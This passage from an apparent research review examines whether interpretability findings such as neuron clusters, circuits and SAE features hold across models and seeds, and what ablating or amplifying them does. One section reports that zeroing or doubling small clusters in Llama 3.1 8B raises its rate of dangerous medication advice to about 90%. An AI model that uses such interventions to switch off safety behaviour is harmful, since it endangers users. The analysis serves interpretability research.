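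A claim about language models in general needs evidence from several models, because a single model is a sample of one. Trott compares this to cognitive science, where researchers study a sample of people to learn about human cognition. The evidence needed also depends on the claim. "Language models develop heads that attend to the previous token" requires only that different models have heads with the same function, and the evidence for this kind of universality is strongest. "This neuron detects commas in every GPT-2" requires a matching neuron in each model, which seems to exist for only a few percent of neurons. Moving a steering direction from one model to another requires their representations to share enough geometry to translate the direction, and the evidence for that is mixed.

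Universality also affects how much work interpretability requires. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2020 and suggested that if it held strongly, researchers could catalogue features once, as in a periodic table. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Automated methods reduce the work of starting again with each model, but Trott argues that researchers would still need a theory of which models resemble each other and why.

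Testing that theory is difficult because few developers release versions of the same model trained with different seeds. Pythia is an exception, but for most large models, outsiders can compare only models that also differ in size, data or architecture. If a cluster found in one model is missing from another, they can't tell whether the seed or one of these other differences is the cause.

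## What happens when a cluster is switched off or amplified

Researchers often test a cluster by zeroing or multiplying its activations and checking whether the output changes as they would expect from the cluster's label. A cluster can pass this test even if it would not recur in another run, and its effect might not extend beyond the prompts used to find it.

### ADAG's state-capital clusters

Arora and colleagues zeroed their clusters one at a time on three of the 50 questions about capitals, whose correct answers are Austin, Sacramento and Atlanta. The table shows the most likely answers afterwards. They report the normal output only for the Austin question, so the other two entries in the first row are estimates, taken from ablations of clusters that seem unrelated to the question, such as a Massachusetts cluster on the Atlanta question.

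| Cluster set to zero | Austin question | Sacramento question | Atlanta question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% | Sacramento, about 93% | Georgia, about 63%; Atlanta, about 34% |
| C2, "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4% | California 87.1% | Georgia 96.5% |
| C1, "state name bias" | Austin 94.1% | Sacramento 74.2% | Atlanta 43.6%; Georgia 34.0% |
| The state's own cluster | Austin 52.7%; Oklahoma 22.1% | Sacramento 89.1% | Georgia 75.8%; Atlanta 5.5% |

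Ablating C2 has the clearest effect. The model then names the state instead of the capital, as expected if C2 supports the step from state to capital. On the Atlanta question, however, "Georgia" already seemed to be the model's top answer before the ablation, so removing C2 only strengthened an existing error.

The clusters for single states have less predictable effects, even when their labels are similar. Zeroing "Dallas Texas" nearly halves the probability of Austin and brings in Oklahoma and Atlanta as candidate answers, as if the model had partly lost the information about the state. Zeroing "Los Angeles California" barely affects Sacramento. Zeroing "Georgia Savannah" makes "Georgia" more likely, although a cluster that represents Georgia should support that answer.

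In Qwen3 32B, a broad capitals cluster and an "Austin Dallas capital" cluster were the only two of 16 whose removal changed the answer to the Austin question. Austin fell from nearly 100% to 1.0% and 2.6%, respectively. So one broad cluster and one local cluster matter most in both models. But without its broad cluster, Qwen mostly produces formatting marks, "City", or "Dallas", not "Texas".

Arora and colleagues built 256 clusters from 10,000 addition problems, then zeroed and doubled those involved in 18 + 24. No intervention changed the top answer, 42. Zeroing a cluster for even sums raised the probabilities of the odd answers 41 and 43 to 2.8% and 1.5%, which fits its label. Models seem to add using many overlapping heuristics, so the remaining clusters can probably make up for the loss of one. A cluster can therefore have a function even if removing it doesn't change the answer.

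The three capitals questions were among the 50 used to build the clusters, all of which have the same wording. The results show that the clusters affect these answers, but not whether C2 would have the same effect on a rephrased question.

### Clusters that change harmful medical advice

In the medication experiment, a message about pills sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice. Arora and colleagues built 20 clusters from about 150 variants of this message. They zeroed or doubled each cluster on the original message, sampled 50 replies each time, and had a language model judge whether each reply was harmful and whether it was coherent. They report results for five of the clusters. The correlation is between a cluster's attribution and the rate of harmful advice across the variants.

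| Cluster | Correlation | Harmful: zeroed | Harmful: doubled | Incoherent: zeroed | Incoherent: doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 28% | 28% | 5% | 5% |
| C3, "pills safety redirect" | −0.70 | 88% | 20% | 21% | 7% |
| C9, "ridiculous-to-introductory" | +0.71 | 12% | 90% | 7% | 13% |
| C16, "urgent medication reminders" | −0.41 | 0% | 52% | 0% | 9% |
| C8, "medication safety deflection" | −0.57 | 0% | 38% | 0% | 16% |
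| C1, "unsafe pill advice framing" | +0.24 | 56% | 38% | 12% | 10% |

The effects of C3 and C9 are far too large to be sampling noise, even though the researchers could pick the strongest of 20 clusters. Incoherent text doesn't explain the effects either. When C3, which has only 13 neurons, was zeroed, 88% of replies were harmful and 21% were incoherent, so at least 67% were both harmful and coherent. When C9, which has only 23 neurons, was doubled, at least 77% were.

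For the other three clusters, zeroing had the opposite effect from what the correlation suggests. C8 contributes more on variants that produce less harmful advice, and its label refers to safety. Zeroing it should have increased harmful advice but instead eliminated it. Zeroing C1, whose label refers to unsafe advice, doubled the rate of harmful advice. Doubling C1 may also have raised the rate, though a change from 28% to 38% is within sampling error for 50 replies.

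The mismatch may arise partly because ADAG explains only the model's scores for the first token of its reply, while the judge evaluates the whole reply. A cluster can promote a cautious opening without making the rest of the advice safe. A cluster's activity could also correlate with safe answers without causing them, if the cluster is most active on messages that are already likely to get a safe answer.

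The correlations extend beyond the original message, but the researchers used all the variants to build the clusters. The correlations also rely on rates of harmful advice from an earlier Transluce study with a different judge. That study found harmful advice in 5.5% of replies to the original message, compared with 28% here, so the percentages depend heavily on how the researchers sample and judge the replies. These results don't show whether C3 would have the same effect on an unrelated medical question.

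### A circuit applied to another prompt

Wu and colleagues tested transfer between the two agreement prompts described earlier, one about senators and one about teachers, by applying each prompt's circuit to the other prompt. The score is the probability of verbs with the correct grammatical number minus the probability of verbs with the wrong one.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
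|---|---|---|---|
| Senators | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| Teachers | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

Wu and colleagues describe the −0.224 as a reversal, in which a circuit patched in to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular ones. (Their list of templates gives a singular verb as the right answer for the teachers prompt, so the reversal was probably in the other direction.) They take the reversal as a warning that steering a circuit may have unpredictable effects on untested templates.

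However, a circuit that did nothing would also get a negative score. The test holds everything outside the circuit at its values on the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents" instead of "The teachers the parent". If the circuit carries none of the relevant information, the model favours a plural verb, as it would on the corrupted prompt, and this counts as wrong. The score would show a reversal only if it were lower than the corrupted prompt's own score, which the comparison doesn't include. The transfer clearly failed, but the senators circuit may just have been irrelevant to the other prompt.

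Transfer in the other direction worked fairly well. The teachers circuit reproduced at least 73% of the change in score on the senators prompt, assuming the corrupted senators prompt also has a negative score. Yet the two circuits share few edges. Wu and colleagues suggest using the overlap between templates' circuits to judge how reliable an intervention will be, but overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict the difference in transfer between them.

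### Concept neurons and general damage

In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) look for neurons in GPT-2 Large that represent a whole concept, such as hate speech. They average the model's last-layer activations over 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments and feed the average into the model as if it were a word. Then they zero each neuron in turn and measure how much the probabilities of a list of hateful words change.

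They also propose switching off a whole cluster at once:

1. Record how strongly the concept vector activates each neuron.
2. Run k-means on these numbers to divide the neurons into k clusters.
3. Average the neurons' effects on the hateful words within each cluster.
4. Set every neuron in the cluster with the highest average to zero.

Because k-means receives a single number for each neuron, each cluster is a range of activation strengths. A neuron that promotes hateful words and one that suppresses them can easily end up in the same cluster, and the average in step 3 won't show this because it ignores the sign of each effect. ADAG's attribution profiles are much better suited to finding neurons with the same function.

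In the single-neuron results, general damage to the model could easily be mistaken for a specific effect. Zeroing the top ten hate-speech neurons cut the average probability of the correct last token in ten hateful sentences to 0.000005. Choosing at random from GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give 0.00002, so the model did worse than guessing. An intervention that ruined the model's predictions on all text could produce the same result, and the test includes no harmless sentences to rule this out. The ten test sentences also came from the 2,000 used to find the neurons.

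The gender experiments include a better control. Zeroing the top "female" neuron lowered the accuracy of the model's gender predictions from 95% to 14% for biographies of women, but accuracy for men stayed at 98%, which rules out a general collapse. This result is partly expected, because the researchers chose the neuron for its effect on feminine words and the test compares the probabilities of masculine and feminine words.

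On a separate collection of 561 sentence pairs about Indian stereotypes, GPT-2 Large preferred the stereotyped sentence 61.3% of the time, and 50.3% after Kavuri and colleagues zeroed eleven "male" neurons. They interpret the drop as the removal of bias, but a model that could no longer tell the sentences apart would also score about 50%. Measuring performance on ordinary text would help distinguish these explanations.

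### Does finding the right place help to change it?

Whether researchers should intervene on the units they identify as responsible has been controversial since at least 2023. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt and then restores activations layer by layer to see where a fact is recovered. Tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit when replacing one fact with another, although editing the weights where a fact is stored should be the best way to change it if tracing finds that location. In one variant of the editing task, tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

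Wang and Veitch (2025) asked in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* whether a successful edit shows that researchers have found where a behaviour is located in a model. In their example, the best possible edits at randomly chosen places could work as well as training the whole model. A successful edit at the place the researchers had picked was therefore little evidence that the behaviour was located there.

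*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) is more favourable to localization. Edits to the components that look up a fact held up better when the question's format changed, and were harder to undo by retraining, than edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. These results suggest that localization can help if it identifies the mechanism, and that success on the original prompts is not enough to show that it has.

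### Replacing a feature with its match from another seed

If a feature's function is stable, ablating its counterpart from another training run should change the output in the same way. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The experiment used five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings, and matched features one to one by decoder direction. For each of 2,560 pairs per setting, Li ablated the two features separately and compared the effects:

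error = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the change in the model's output when the original feature is ablated, δ′ is the change when its match is ablated, and the sums run over 500 images not used to train the SAEs. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, a match whose effect on every image is half the original's just passes.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
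|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Pairs that pass | 12% | 41% | 70% |
| Pairs that pass, if encoder and decoder similarities both exceed 0.7 | 59% | 79% | 89% |
| Features that pass with all four other SAEs | 8% | 33% | 58% |

When Li shuffled the matches so that each feature took another feature's partner, none of 4,608 pairs passed. The passes among the unshuffled matches are therefore good evidence that some features have the same function across seeds. Every pair that passed in these settings had both similarities above 0.7, so the usual cutoff is a useful filter. But it also lets through many pairs with different effects, 41% of them at layer 6 of DINOv2.

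Dictionary size again made a large difference. At layer 11 of DINOv2, 70% of pairs passed with 3,072 features, but only 41% passed with 6,144.

A short calculation shows why the usual cutoff is too lenient here. Li also compares what the two features add at their own layer, before later layers process it:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

In this formula, c is the similarity of the two directions, ρ is the similarity of the two features' strengths across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. For given values of c and ρ, the error is lowest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)², so it can be 0.25 or less only if cρ is at least 0.87. Two features with a direction similarity of 0.7 have a layer error of at least 0.51, even if they fire in exactly the same pattern.

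In each setting, the layer error correctly predicted whether a pair would pass the full test in all but 23 to 34 of 2,560 cases. Researchers could therefore use it to screen matches with less computation, but not to replace the full test. One pair had a layer error of only 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on a new set of images.

Firing patterns matter even more when the underlying models differ. *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that features from models trained with different seeds have decoder similarities of around 0.9, but that one model's SAE fails badly on the other model's activations because its encoder no longer works. An ablation needs the encoder to determine how much of each feature to remove, so similar decoder directions are not enough to carry it over to another model.

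Li's results cover single features in image models, so they may not carry over to clusters in language models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* mentions a 2026 benchmark that uses ablation effects and substitution tests to compare ways of matching SAE features across seeds. Such a benchmark could show which methods find interchangeable features, but whole clusters need a separate test.

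### How different clusters could have the same effect

Switching off or amplifying a cluster can have a consistent effect even when the cluster's members change between runs. A few neurons may produce most of the effect, with every run grouping those neurons together but varying the rest. Or clusters with different members may cover the same subspace, as unstable SAE features collectively seem to do.

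In the earlier example of a plane, if we ignore sign, ablating one SAE's "east" and "north" features removes the same activity as ablating the other's "northeast" and "northwest" features, and so has the same effect on the model. A cluster that contains the whole plane therefore works equally well in either dictionary.

However, ablating "east" alone removes only the eastward activity, and we can't do that with the other SAE's two features, even if we scale them separately. If eastward and northward activity are equally large and uncorrelated, the best choice is to remove half of each feature, which gives an error of 0.5 and fails Li's test. Clusters could therefore transfer better than their members, but only if they include enough of the subspace.

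Li tried replacing a feature with several features from the other SAE, each with its own weight. This raised the number of passing pairs at layer 6 of DINOv2 only from 304 to 345, so the failures don't seem to arise mainly from one feature splitting into several. But this method can't undo a rotation, as the plane shows, so the result doesn't rule out a shared subspace.

Birardi and Paulo provide some direct evidence that different groups can have the same effect. They could steer the model to "Austin" about equally well with two Texas groups that had almost no overlap. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that functional behaviour does not guarantee feature reproducibility. Someone who only wants to control one model can keep using a cluster that works, as with a useful SAE feature.

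The effect of such a cluster may depend on the prompts, which is an argument against trusting it. Attribution selects units that matter on particular prompts, so testing the cluster on those prompts favors it. Wu and colleagues found agreement templates whose circuits share almost no edges, so a cluster from one template might do nothing on another. Keeping the cluster fixed doesn't address this dependence on prompts.

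### Telling the explanations apart

The two explanations predict different results on new prompts, so researchers can test them. They also need to rule out a third possibility, that the intervention damages the model in general.

| Check | The function is stable but the members vary | The effect depends on the original prompts | The intervention causes general damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts and templates | Same effect | Effect weakens or disappears | Similar damage |
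| Random clusters of the same size | Little effect | Little effect | Often as much damage |
| Clusters from repeat runs on other prompts | Same effect | Each works mainly on its own prompts | Similar damage |
| Other tasks | Little change | Little change | Performance falls |

Holding out prompts is difficult when a cluster is about one specific thing. If Dallas is the only Texan city in the data and the researcher leaves it out, the method may never find a Texas cluster. A better test would be to build the clusters from the original 50 questions, then ablate the Texas cluster on a question about Houston and on a rewording of the Dallas question. For the medication clusters, the equivalent test would use messages about other medicines, written from scratch rather than edited from the original.

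Comparing a cluster with randomly chosen neurons is a weak test of the clustering, because most of Llama's 460,000 neurons have almost no effect on any given answer. If the cluster has a larger effect, that shows that attribution found important neurons, but not that the clustering grouped them well. To test the grouping, researchers should zero random sets of 13 neurons drawn from those that passed ADAG's cutoff, preferably in the same layers as C3's. If many of these sets also raised the rate of harmful advice to nearly 88%, the effect of zeroing C3 would be little evidence that its neurons belong together.

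Researchers could repeat the experiment by restarting k-means from several seeds and then rebuilding the clusters from different halves of the prompts. They would match each new cluster to C3 by its neurons, apply the same intervention, and compare the effects with a measure like Li's error. A low Jaccard index with a low error would mean the clusters are interchangeable for this purpose. If both are high, the clusters share many neurons, but one of the few that changed is important.

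Side effects are the easiest to check. Li and Subramani ran tests on held-out examples and other tasks. A similar test of C3 could measure how well Llama answers ordinary medical questions and solves unrelated problems with the cluster zeroed. Arora and colleagues measured coherence, but only in replies to the original message, and a model can write coherently while making many more errors.
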